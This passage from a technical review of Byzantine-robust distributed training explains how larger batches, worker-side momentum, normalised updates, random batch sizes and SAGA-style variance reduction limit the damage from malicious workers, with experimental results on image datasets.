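With eight workers, one of them Byzantine, and c = 1, the second fraction is (1/8 · 2)/(7/8) = 2/7. With three Byzantine workers, it is (3/8 · 4)/(5/8) = 12/5, which is 8.4 times as large. The cube root of 8.4 is 2.03, so b* roughly doubles at the same budget. For example, if σ² = 100, LF₀ = 10 and the honest workers' budget is 7 million gradient evaluations, b* rises from 84 to 170.

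The choice of c = 1 has little influence on this ratio, since any other fixed value gives a factor between 1.6 and 2.3. Keeping c the same while the Byzantine share triples is a more serious simplification, because the proven guarantees of real aggregators get worse as attackers approach a majority. The published version of the work, *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2024), repeats the derivation with the robustness coefficient κ, replacing cδ with (κ/2)(1 − 1/(n − f)). With the bounds on κ that Allouah and colleagues proved, b* then grows by a factor of about 1.8 for Krum and 2.9 for both medians.

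The minimum is shallow, which helps because an operator rarely knows σ², L or δ. Compared with using b*, doubling the batch size raises the sum of the two terms that depend on b by 14%, halving it raises the sum by 11%, and quadrupling it raises the sum by 67%. These figures describe an upper bound, and the batch size that minimises the bound may not train the best model.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

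To see whether real training follows the same pattern, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. They split the data at random and tested four aggregators under ALIE attacks. Every run used momentum with β = 0.9 and made 160 passes over the data, so the number of updates fell from about 31,000 at b = 32 to fewer than 1,000 at b = 1,024. For each setting, they tried eight initial learning rates and kept the best final test accuracy.

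The table gives the accuracies in per cent. Three of the eight workers were Byzantine in every column except the last.

| Batch size b | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Centered clipping | Centered clipping, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38.55 | 63.11 | 33.11 | 72.83 | 92.52 |
| 64 | 54.15 | 70.88 | 55.66 | 79.45 | 91.74 |
| 128 | 55.98 | 82.08 | 66.38 | 84.94 | 90.63 |
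| 256 | 59.28 | 87.62 | 82.47 | 87.25 | 89.40 |
| 512 | 83.42 | 86.95 | 83.25 | 87.46 | 88.78 |
| 1,024 | 83.45 | 84.75 | 80.94 | 83.70 | 85.50 |

Under attack, larger local batches improve accuracy by a large margin, in addition to any gain from momentum. With centered clipping, accuracy rises from 72.83% at a batch size of b = 32 to 87.46% at b = 512, then falls to 83.70% at b = 1,024. With the coordinate-wise median, it rises by 50 points between b = 32 and b = 512.

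Without an attack, accuracy with centered clipping falls with each increase in batch size, from 92.52% to 85.50%. Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of the attack from that of the batch size. The attack lowers accuracy by 19.7 points at b = 32 but by only 1.3 at b = 512, where most of the shortfall from 92.52% comes from the larger batch.

The best batch size also increased with the number of attackers, as the formula implies. When the number of attackers rose from one to three, the best batch size went from 128 to 512 for centered clipping and the coordinate-wise median, from 128 to 256 for the geometric median, and from 512 to 1,024 for Krum.

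The formula's factor for this experiment falls from 2.03 to 1.8 when N counts only honest workers' evaluations, of which there were 7 million with one attacker and 5 million with three. The experiment is too coarse to test this factor, because Yang and colleagues tried only powers of two and neighbouring results are often nearly equal, such as Krum's 83.42% and 83.45%. They also report one figure per setting, without error bars. The results support the claim that the best batch grows with the number of attackers, but not any particular rate of growth.

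#### Other attacks

Larger batches do not help against every attack. In one test, three Byzantine workers sent −10 times their true values. With centered clipping, accuracy was 88.92% at b = 32, barely higher at b = 64, and only 83.93% at b = 1,024. Such conspicuous messages do limited damage even when the honest gradients are noisy, so a larger batch mainly reduces the number of updates.

Under inner product manipulation (IPM), the accuracy of centered clipping rose from 83.60% at b = 32 to 88.48% at b = 256. The coordinate-wise median barely improved, peaking at 84.28% at b = 64. Krum stayed at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, at every batch size.

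Krum's preference for identical messages helps explain this failure. When three of eight workers are attackers, Krum scores each message by adding up its distances to the three nearest others. If the attackers all send the same vector, two of those distances are zero for each of their messages, while an honest message has three non-zero distances. Larger batches bring the honest messages closer together and should make the attack harder, but even 1,024 samples per worker were not enough to prevent it.

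#### Workers with different data

Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which each worker held a different mix of image classes, one attacker used ALIE, and the geometric median was the aggregator. Increasing the batch size from b = 32 to b = 512 raised accuracy from 10.16% to 32.90%, a real gain, but the model was still poor. Averaging each message with its nearest neighbours before aggregation raised accuracy to about 80%. Differences between the workers' data were the most important source of disagreement in this test.

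### Why large batches lose accuracy

The falling accuracy in the last column of the table is a familiar problem in ordinary training. The term A₃b partly explains it. A model that receives fewer than 1,000 updates has less opportunity to improve than one that receives 31,000, even if each update is more accurate. Larger steps can compensate only up to a point, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters.

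A second explanation concerns generalisation, the model's performance on data it did not see in training. Under this hypothesis, the noise in small batches pushes the model out of narrow minima and into wide ones, where small differences between training and test data matter less. The two explanations are hard to separate when the number of passes over the data is fixed, because a larger batch then reduces both the noise and the number of updates.

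#### Normalised momentum

Yang and colleagues responded to the loss with a method called ByzSGDnm, short for Byzantine-robust SGD with normalised momentum. Workers send momentum as before and the server aggregates it into a vector A. The server then divides A by its own length before taking the step:

x ← x − γ · A/‖A‖

Normalisation gives every step length γ. With plain momentum, steps shrink with the gradient, which is a disadvantage when there are few steps. Normalisation also prevents attackers from changing a step's length, so they can influence only its direction.

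The drawback is that the server takes a full-length step even when A consists mostly of error. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, use an inequality that makes the condition explicit. One step lowers the loss by at least

γ · (‖∇F(x)‖ − 2‖A − ∇F(x)‖)

minus a term of order γ². This guarantees progress only if the error is less than half as long as the gradient, whereas the downhill condition for plain SGD allows an error almost as long as the gradient. Accurate gradients are therefore especially valuable to this method.

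When all workers draw from the same data, the average gradient norm under ByzSGDnm falls as 1/T^(1/4). Normalised momentum without attackers has the same rate, although attackers enlarge the constant. The leading term of the bound depends on the total budget N but not on how the workers divide it into batches. The best batch size still rises with δ but no longer grows with the budget.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with three ALIE attackers, normalisation improved the result for every aggregator at both batch sizes shown here:

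| Aggregator | b = 32, plain | b = 32, normalised | b = 512, plain | b = 512, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 38.55% | 43.47% | 83.42% | 85.12% |
| Geometric median | 63.11% | 69.45% | 86.95% | 89.13% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 33.11% | 61.28% | 83.25% | 86.03% |
| Centered clipping | 72.83% | 78.50% | 87.46% | 88.53% |

These gains are much smaller than those from the larger batch, except with the coordinate-wise median at b = 32. Normalisation also recovers some of the accuracy lost when the batch is too large. With centered clipping at b = 1,024, it raised accuracy from 83.70% to 87.89% under attack and from 85.50% to 88.47% without one.

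Normalisation did not help in every case. Krum under IPM remained at 10%. Against workers that sent −10 times their true values, normalisation lowered Krum's result at b = 1,024 from 85.68% to 82.22%.

#### Training time

Large batches have a practical advantage that gradient counts do not measure, because a graphics card processes many samples in parallel and fewer rounds mean less communication. Yang and colleagues timed 160 passes with centered clipping and no attack. The 2024 version of their paper also reports the time to reach 75% accuracy with three ALIE attackers.

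| Batch size b | 160 passes, plain momentum | Time to 75% under attack, plain | Time to 75% under attack, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,007 s | not reached | 1,465 s |
| 64 | 986 s | 727 s | 112 s |
| 128 | 522 s | 77 s | 109 s |
| 256 | 367 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| 512 | 315 s | 87 s | 61 s |
| 1,024 | 309 s | 151 s | 81 s |

Increasing the local batch size from 32 to 512 made the same number of gradient evaluations 6.4 times faster. Increasing it again to 1,024 saved only six more seconds and nearly doubled the time that plain momentum needed to reach 75% accuracy. Normalisation added almost no time. These figures come from eight workers with one older graphics card each, and the batch size at which the savings stop depends on the hardware and the network.

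### Newer tests of normalised updates

ResNet-20 is very small by current standards, and later work has extended normalised updates to other models and to workers with different data. Bolatov and colleagues proved that when workers have different data, all the gradient-noise terms vanish as training continues, leaving a floor of 4κζ on the gradient norm. Their κ bounds the distance itself instead of its square. On MNIST, with three sign-flipping attackers among 20 workers, normalisation raised accuracy from 81.8% with plain momentum to about 86% with the same decaying learning rate. Under two other attacks, the methods performed about equally well.

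Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, tested larger networks, including ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a language model with 38 million. The Muon optimiser normalises the update of each weight matrix separately, so that the update acts about equally strongly in every direction. The 25 workers had very different data, and five were Byzantine. On ResNet-18, under an attack in which Byzantine workers copy an honest worker to give its data too much weight, plain momentum reached 29.7%, normalised momentum 44.3% and Muon 84.3%.

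Most of Muon's lead reflects faster learning in general. Without any attack, Muon reached 88.0% in the same 500 rounds, while normalised momentum reached 49.0%. To separate faster learning from robustness, Malinovsky and colleagues started both Muon and a version that only rescales each tensor (a block of parameters) from the same trained model. Under two attacks, Muon then lost 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points less than the rescaling version, and the 0.8-point difference was within the margin of error.

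Both 2026 papers keep the batch size fixed while varying other settings. Their results support adding normalisation but do not show how the best batch size changes in larger models.

### Larger batches and majority votes

SignSGD with majority vote, which uses a different aggregator, provides more direct evidence on batch size. Each worker sends only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and the server adopts the majority's sign. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many attackers the method can withstand.

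The most harmful thing that attackers can do is send the wrong sign in every coordinate. Let p be the probability that an honest worker's sign is correct. On average, a share (1 − δ)p of the votes is then correct, and this must exceed one half. The Byzantine share must therefore stay below

δ < 1 − 1/(2p)

A larger batch raises p. With 27 workers, p must exceed 0.75 to withstand 9 attackers and 0.964 to withstand 13. If the noise is normally distributed, reaching 0.964 takes a batch about seven times as large as reaching 0.75.

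Mengoli and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST. With b = 64, training failed when more than 33% of the 27 workers were Byzantine. With b = 256 it failed at 48%, and with b = 512 it still converged at 48%. The agreement with the sevenfold estimate may be partly luck, because there was one run per setting and the signal differs between coordinates. Each worker also computed 102,400 gradients at b = 512, compared with 32,000 at b = 64, so the experiment shows that larger batches increase the tolerance for attackers, but not that they are the best use of a fixed gradient budget.

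The formula also shows why a fixed batch eventually becomes too small. As the gradient approaches zero, an honest worker's sign becomes nearly random, so p approaches one half and the tolerable share of attackers approaches zero. Mengoli and colleagues avoid this in their convergence proof by setting the batch size equal to the number of rounds, so a run that is ten times as long needs a hundred times as many gradient evaluations.

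### Batches that grow during training

A batch that is large enough for the end of training is wastefully large at the start. Developers of language models often start with small batches and increase them during training, for reasons unrelated to attacks. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in attack-free training in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*

They first measured gradient noise in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The theory so far treats σ² as a constant, but they found that the variance grows with the distance between the current parameters x and the starting point x₀. A good fit was

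σ²(x) ≈ v₀ + v₁ · ‖x − x₀‖^a

where v₀ and v₁ are constants and the exponent a rose from 0.98 for the smallest model to 1.49 for the largest. They took these measurements at randomly perturbed parameters, so the noise along an actual training path may differ.

Their schedule multiplies the initial batch by 1 + (v₁/v₀) · ‖x − x₀‖^a, rounded up to a power of two. This keeps the estimated variance of the averaged gradient at or below its initial level. They compared the schedule with a small and a large fixed batch. For each model, all three runs used the same number of training tokens. The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

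| Parameters | Small fixed batch | Large fixed batch | Growing batch | Updates, relative to small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 8.8% |
| 600 million | 2.92 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 8.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.3% |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss for every model and took 20% to 40% less time than the small batch. For the two larger models, the large fixed batch also beat the small one, even though only the small-batch runs had an individually tuned learning rate. Whether large batches reduce accuracy, as they did on CIFAR-10, therefore depends on the model, the data and which batch sizes count as small.

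In theory, attackers strengthen the case for increasing the batch size during training. The downhill condition requires a batch larger than κσ²/‖∇F(x)‖², and this threshold rises as the gradient shrinks, even if σ² stays constant. Suppose the squared gradient norm halves every 100 rounds and a batch of one is enough for the first 100. The required batch then doubles every 100 rounds and reaches 512 in the last 100 of 1,000 rounds. On this schedule, a worker computes 102,300 gradients, whereas using a batch of 512 in every round would take 512,000.

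The rule that Fazla and colleagues used would need changes for this purpose, because it does not account for the share of Byzantine workers or the size of the gradient. However, once v₀, v₁ and a are known, the server can calculate the next batch size from its own copy of the parameters, so Byzantine workers have no noise estimates to falsify.

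## Averaging each worker's gradients over time with momentum

A worker can also reduce its gradient noise with momentum, by sending a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one. This requires no extra gradient evaluations, but the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model.

### A batch spread over many rounds

In each round, worker i computes a gradient gᵢ at the current model, updates its momentum vector mᵢ and sends the result to the server:

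mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

The number β is the total weight on past gradients. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it has weight 0.09, and a gradient from k rounds ago has weight 0.1 · 0.9ᵏ.

Suppose the noise in each gradient is independent and has variance σ². Multiplying noise by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. After many rounds, the variance of the momentum vector is therefore

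(1 − β)²σ² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

Li, Liu and Yi (2026) show in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* that this formula holds even when the true gradient changes from round to round, because such changes affect only the mean of the momentum vector. With β = 0.9, the variance is 0.1/1.9 = 1/19 of σ². The worker's message then has the same variance as the average gradient over a batch of 19, although the worker computes only one gradient per round.

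| β | Batch with the same noise, (1 + β)/(1 − β) | Average age of the gradients in rounds, β/(1 − β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.97 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 99 |

The variance reductions from momentum and local batches multiply, so a worker with b = 32 and β = 0.9 sends messages with a variance of σ²/608. Even this reduction may not be enough, since Yang and colleagues gained a lot from larger batches in CIFAR-10 runs that already used β = 0.9.

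The reduction also takes time to build up. If a worker initializes its momentum vector to its first gradient, the vector's variance starts at σ². With β = 0.9, it falls to 0.17σ² after ten more rounds and 0.07σ² after twenty.

### The lag behind the current gradient

With β = 0.9, the gradients in a momentum vector are nine rounds old on average. If the true gradient falls by 0.1 per round, the momentum vector is too large by about 0.9. Under the smoothness assumption, a step of size γ along the aggregator's output A changes the gradient by at most Lγ‖A‖, so the lag is roughly at most

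Lγ‖A‖ · β/(1 − β)

Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound eleven times as large. To limit the lag, the operator must reduce the step size roughly in proportion to 1 − β.

Lag helps attackers less than noise does. When all workers draw from the same data, they average gradients from the same sequence of models, so lag shifts all honest messages equally and does not spread them farther apart. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) bases its convergence proof on this observation. Honest workers' momentum vectors move toward one another during training, even though they deviate from the true gradient. Because the honest vectors are less scattered, a false message is harder to hide among them.

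### Why workers must average before the server aggregates

In ordinary training, the server can apply momentum after averaging the workers' gradients, or each worker can apply it before the server averages. Both orders give the same result because averaging and momentum are linear, but with a robust aggregator the order affects the result.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and honest gradients have a standard deviation of 10. Attackers using ALIE send values 15 below the honest mean, or 1.5 standard deviations, which pushes the aggregator's output downward in every round. If the server averages these outputs over time, it smooths their random fluctuations but doesn't remove the downward push.

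If the workers first average their gradients over time with β = 0.9, the standard deviation of honest messages falls to 10/√19, or about 2.3. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations is then only 3.4. Attackers who still shift their messages by 15 are now 6.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a robust aggregator can easily limit their influence. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that averaging exposes a persistent false shift because honest noise cancels over time and the shift does not.

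Their lower bound for permutation-invariant methods leads to the same conclusion. Server-side momentum is such a method, because the output of the usual aggregators does not depend on which worker sent which message. Its error floor is therefore still of order δσ²/μ, even though it uses past rounds. The bound does not apply to worker-side momentum, because that method keeps a separate average for each worker.

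Byzantine workers don't have to follow the momentum formula, so the defence works only by bringing the honest messages closer together.

### From an observation to a proof

Farhadkhani and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault as the first to discuss worker momentum as a defence. Its experiments showed that momentum helped some aggregators withstand ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM), but the paper gave no theoretical explanation.

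Karimireddy and colleagues independently supplied a proof for workers that draw from the same data. Yang and colleagues used its full bound on the average squared gradient norm to find the best batch size. Apart from constants and smaller terms, that bound is

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

This bound has no error floor, so attackers can slow training but cannot stall it. Adding workers shrinks the 1/n term but not the δ term. The proof requires 1 − β to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so in a run four times as long, each worker must average its gradients over about twice as many rounds.

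In CIFAR-10 tests with 25 workers and batches of 32, momentum generally improved all five aggregators tested, especially against the ALIE and IPM attacks. These tests used the traditional implementation, m ← βm + g, which omits the factor 1 − β. With β = 0.9, leaving it out makes the momentum vector ten times as long. Switching between the two forms therefore requires adjusting the step size and, with centered clipping, the clipping radius.

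The guarantee for centered clipping held only when at most about 10% of workers were Byzantine, and it required knowing the noise level. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine for six other aggregators, including the geometric median, trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. In their tests of four attacks on three image datasets, combining momentum with a robust aggregator worked best, while using only one of the two performed poorly against some attacks.

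### Which part of the error floor momentum removes

Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis to workers with different data. For smooth non-convex losses, their bounds on the average squared gradient norm have the following form, apart from constants:

- without momentum: (F₀ + σ²)/√T + κσ² + κζ²
- with momentum: (F₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T + κζ²

Here F₀ is the initial loss minus the minimum loss. Momentum removes κσ² from the error floor but does not speed up convergence, because the first term falls as 1/√T in both bounds.

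The noise term disappears because the theorem sets β according to the step size, with β = 1 − 32γL and γ proportional to 1/√T. At the largest step size the theorem allows, β equals 1 − 1/√T, which is 0.99 for a run of 10,000 rounds. The variance of the momentum vectors is then about σ²/(2√T), which shrinks as the run gets longer, whereas the variance of raw gradients stays at σ² at any step size.

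The term κζ² remains because averaging over time cannot remove the differences between workers' gradients that come from their different data. If Ana's gradient is always 0, Ben's 2 and Chloe's 4, their running averages are also 0, 2 and 4. Ruan and colleagues proved a matching lower bound that applies both with and without momentum. Their proof uses the same kind of artificial aggregator as their lower bound for noise.

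Their theorems also cover a weaker assumption, that the mean squared distance between honest workers' full gradients and their mean is at most ζ² + B²‖∇F(x)‖², where B is a constant. The floor with momentum is then of order κζ²/(1 − κB²). For example, when κ = 0.25, raising B² from 0 to 2 doubles the floor.

#### Tests with small batches

To check these predictions, Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 workers. They tested Krum, trimmed mean and both medians, and compared them with a plain average over honest workers only. They began without any attackers:

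- With batches of 64 and very different data, momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust aggregators fell short of the plain average.
- With batches of one and similar data, robust training without momentum was much worse than the plain average. With momentum it did about as well.

Noise can do harm even without attackers because a robust aggregator does not return the exact mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, a gap that adding workers does not remove. They also trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before it. With a batch size of one and no attackers, both medians and Krum learned only the two most common classes. Momentum should reduce this problem because each message then averages gradients from several classes.

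Ruan and colleagues next made four of the 17 workers Byzantine. The workers used batches of one and held very different data. The attackers used ALIE, sign flipping or label flipping, in which they train on false labels. Momentum improved training loss and test accuracy in every case but did not match the plain average over honest workers. A small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with batches of four, showed the same pattern. The results are learning curves without exact figures, so they support the direction of the theory more than the size of the effect.

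### How long the average should be

A larger β always reduces noise but does not always produce a better model. Malinovsky and colleagues varied β in CIFAR-10 image classification, with batches of 128 and data that differed greatly between workers. The attackers shifted each coordinate of the honest mean by about 0.45 standard deviations in the direction opposite to its sign. The table shows accuracy in per cent after at most 500 rounds, for plain updates and for Muon.

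| Update | Attack | β = 0.97 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 17.8 | 39.8 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
| Plain | Shifted mean | 15.1 | 24.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Muon | None | 78.3 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
| Muon | Shifted mean | 51.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 | 73.4 |

Under attack, Muon did best with a short average and plain updates did best with none. The longest average reduced accuracy even without attackers, which suggests that lag in the average caused much of the drop in accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues chose the step sizes at β = 0.9 and kept them for other values, although the theory requires smaller steps and longer runs as β increases.

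Muon also lost only 2.1 points to the attack without momentum, compared with 14.0 points at β = 0.9. Most of the spread between honest workers' messages may have come from differences in their data, and momentum cannot reduce that part of the spread. That would explain why momentum gave little protection, but not why the attack became more harmful as β increased. The practical lesson for operators is to tune β together with the step size rather than make it as large as possible.

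### Correcting the lag

In 2019, Cutkosky and Orabona proposed a version of momentum called STORM for ordinary training. It is also known as momentum-based variance reduction. The worker draws a sample ξ and computes its gradient twice, once at the new model and once at the previous one:

vᵢ ← g(x_new; ξ) + β · (vᵢ − g(x_old; ξ))

The difference between the two gradients estimates how much the true gradient has changed. The worker adds this difference to its old average to bring the average up to date.

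Suppose the true gradient at x is x itself, and the sample's gradient is x − 3, so it is always 3 too low. The model moves from 10 to 9, and the old average is exactly 10. The sample's gradient is 7 at the old model and 6 at the new one. With β = 0.9, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Calculation | Result | Error (the true gradient is 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary momentum | 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 6 | 9.6 | +0.6 |
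| STORM | 6 + 0.9 · (10 − 7) | 8.7 | −0.3 |

The error of ordinary momentum combines a lag of +0.9 with noise of −0.3, while STORM leaves only the noise. The lag vanishes completely here because the sample's gradient is wrong by the same amount at both models. In general, the two errors cancel only approximately, and they cancel well if the models are close together. The theory therefore requires the loss on each sample to be smooth, a stronger assumption than smoothness of the average loss.

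With less lag, the worker can average over more rounds, so Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β proportional to γ² instead of γ. For workers with the same data, the squared gradient norm then falls as 1/T^(2/3) instead of 1/T^(1/2). The corrected method therefore needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reach a gradient norm of ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ for ordinary momentum.

Each round requires two gradient evaluations per sample, and the worker must store the previous model. But the worker never needs to revisit a sample in a later round, so the method also works on a stream of fresh data.

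### Averaging twice

Li and colleagues developed two methods that add a second running average. In Byz-DM21, each worker first computes an ordinary momentum vector vᵢ and then averages these vectors over time:

uᵢ ← β · uᵢ + (1 − β) · vᵢ

With η = 1 − β, the variance of uᵢ is σ² · η(2 − 2η + η²)/(2 − η)³. For β = 0.9, this is about σ²/38, roughly half the variance of a single average. The ratio of the two variances approaches one half as β approaches 1.

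The second average also doubles the average age of the gradients, from 9 rounds to 18. A single average with β = 0.947 has the same average age and a variance of σ²/37, so an operator could get nearly all of the variance reduction by increasing β instead of averaging twice.

The second average may be more useful for compression. In both methods, workers save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of the change in their average. Compression adds its own error, which interacts with the gradient noise. In the convergence bounds of Li and colleagues, one of the resulting terms shrinks with the fourth power of 1 − β, while in an earlier method with a single average it shrinks with the square.

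The second method, Byz-VR-DM21, applies the STORM correction to the first average. This reduces the number of rounds from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³. Both methods still have an error floor of order κζ² when workers hold different data.

#### Tests with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine

Li and colleagues first trained a logistic regression model on a9a, a dataset of 32,561 records with 123 features each. Eight of the 20 workers were Byzantine. Workers drew one sample per round, used β = 0.9 and sent 10% of the entries. The attacks were ALIE, IPM, sign flipping and label flipping.

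They also measured the variance of the honest messages, which few studies report. Byz-VR-DM21 kept this variance low even after training had converged. Byz-DM21 reached about the same level as Byz-VR-MARINA without computing full gradients, which Byz-VR-MARINA does occasionally. Both new methods reduced the training loss quickly, while Byz-VR-MARINA's loss fluctuated strongly under attack. However, Byz-VR-MARINA used a different form of compression that sends randomly chosen entries, so gradient noise may not explain the whole difference.

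The next table shows results on images, again with eight of 20 workers Byzantine. The aggregator averaged each message with its nearest neighbours, then took the geometric median of the results. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters. Each figure is the highest accuracy, in per cent, reached in 5,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Method | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
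|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | Single average | 64.14 | 64.90 | 72.75 | 80.12 |
| | Byz-DM21 | 63.47 | 64.26 | 65.98 | 78.42 |
| | Byz-VR-DM21 | 68.63 | 66.20 | 73.34 | 81.19 |
| CIFAR-10, different data | Single average | 20.23 | 27.41 | 66.05 | 65.25 |
| | Byz-DM21 | 55.80 | 55.64 | 57.13 | 68.13 |
| | Byz-VR-DM21 | 59.36 | 61.36 | 64.15 | 70.49 |
| FEMNIST | Single average | 72.94 | 75.37 | 76.07 | 80.23 |
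| | Byz-DM21 | 79.45 | 79.01 | 80.35 | 81.49 |
| | Byz-VR-DM21 | 79.40 | 80.05 | 80.50 | 81.72 |

On CIFAR-10, the second average lowered accuracy under every attack when workers had similar data. When their data differed, it raised accuracy by 36 points under ALIE and 28 under IPM but lowered it by 9 under label flipping. On FEMNIST, it helped in every case.

The STORM correction helped more consistently, and Byz-VR-DM21, which uses it, improved on Byz-DM21 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But the correction requires computing two gradients per sample, so Byz-VR-DM21 used twice as much gradient computation as Byz-DM21 for the same number of steps.

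### When attackers change identity

All these guarantees assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. In practice, volunteers join and leave, hardware fails intermittently, and an attacker may control a machine only for a while. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied what happens when the set of Byzantine workers changes.

When a Byzantine worker becomes honest again, its momentum vector still contains its earlier false gradients. Their contribution halves about every 7 rounds with β = 0.9 and about every 69 with β = 0.99. If eight of 17 workers are Byzantine and the attacker moves to eight others, up to 16 momentum vectors may contain false gradients. A robust aggregator can then no longer rely on a majority of honest momentum vectors, even though most workers are honest in every round.

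Dorfman and colleagues showed that an attack tailored to β can use this memory to bias all the momentum vectors at once, even if the set of Byzantine workers changes in only about √T of the T rounds.

Large batches avoid the problem because they use no past gradients, but they require much more computation. To match the convergence of momentum over T rounds, each worker would need a batch of order T in every round, or about T² gradient evaluations in total. For a run of 1,024 rounds, that is around a million per worker, compared with 1,024 for momentum.

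#### Random batch sizes

Dorfman and colleagues' remedy gets the benefit of a large batch on average while rarely computing one. The technique is called multi-level Monte Carlo. Let A_b be the aggregator's output when every worker averages b samples at the current model. In each round, the server draws a batch size at random: 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it draws b, it updates the model with

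A₁ + b · (A_b − A_(b/2))

A batch of size b has probability 1/b, so the factor b exactly compensates for how rarely it occurs. Averaged over the random draw, the estimate is

A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₄ − A₂) + …

All terms except the last cancel, leaving the output for the largest permitted batch. The method caps the batch at T and uses A₁ alone if the drawn size exceeds T. With 1,024 rounds, the estimate has the same mean as if every worker had used a batch of 1,024, but a worker computes only about 10 gradients per round on average. This removes most of the persistent bias the attackers introduce. Individual estimates are still noisy, but the noise averages out over many small steps.

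Because the method uses no gradients from earlier rounds, attackers can change identity between rounds without weakening its guarantee. Identities only have to stay fixed while the workers compute a batch. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Karimireddy and colleagues, in which attackers can change identity after every gradient.

If identities can also change within a round, the server must also check the distance between A_b and A_(b/2), which should be smaller for larger b. If they are too far apart, the server discards the correction and uses A₁. With this check, the method tolerates about √T rounds with such changes before its convergence rate suffers. However, the proof assumes a hard limit on the noise of every gradient, not just on its variance.

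#### Tests with changing attackers

Dorfman and colleagues compared their random-batch method with momentum on MNIST, giving both the same number of gradient evaluations. Eight of the 17 workers, chosen again at random at regular intervals, flipped the signs of their gradients. The random-batch method reached about the same accuracy at every interval, the shortest being five rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed even when the set changed only every 100 rounds, while momentum with β = 0.9 still worked well with a change every 20 rounds.

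In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 25 workers, each worker could become Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than random batches when about 9% of workers were Byzantine on average, but random batches did much better when the average was about a third and Byzantine workers were in the majority in some rounds.

The theory and experiments cover only workers that draw from the same data. Dorfman and colleagues note that applying the method directly to workers with different data gives weaker guarantees. They also leave open whether a check like theirs could protect momentum when the set of Byzantine workers changes over time.

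## SAGA and SVRG methods that correct each gradient with stored ones

Momentum with a fixed β leaves a fixed share of the gradient noise, however close the model is to a solution. A worker with a fixed dataset can reduce the noise further because it draws the same samples repeatedly. If it stores an old gradient for each sample, it can estimate how far that sample's gradient is from the average and subtract the difference. The noise then fades as training converges, without larger batches or smaller steps.

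Researchers developed this idea for ordinary training, where persistent noise keeps SGD from settling at a minimum. *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (2026) traces the modern methods to the stochastic average gradient method (SAG); SAGA and the stochastic variance-reduced gradient method (SVRG) came soon after. A SAGA worker stores one old gradient per sample, while an SVRG worker stores an old copy of the model and its full gradient.

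### The SAGA correction

Write g(x; j) for the gradient of sample j at model x, and φⱼ for the model at which the worker last computed that sample's gradient. The worker keeps a table of the m stored gradients g(φⱼ; j). In each round it does the following:

1. It draws a sample j at random and computes the new gradient g(x; j).
2. It subtracts the stored gradient of the same sample.
3. It adds the average of all m stored gradients and sends the result.
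4. It overwrites the stored gradient of sample j with the new one.

The message is therefore

vᵢ = g(x; j) − g(φⱼ; j) + (1/m) · Σₖ g(φₖ; k)

Suppose a worker has two samples, with gradients x − 1 and x + 1. The full gradient is their average, x, so the solution is x = 0. At the solution, the plain one-sample gradients are −1 and +1. Their variance is 1, and it never falls. Now suppose the current model is x = 0.1, and the worker last drew sample 1 at x = 0.1 and sample 2 at x = 0.3.

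| Sample drawn | New gradient | Stored gradient | Average of stored gradients | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The true gradient is 0.1. Each message is off by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01, a hundredth of its uncorrected value. The constants −1 and +1, which caused all the noise, cancel because they appear in both the new and the stored gradient. The remaining error arises because the worker computed the stored gradients at different models.

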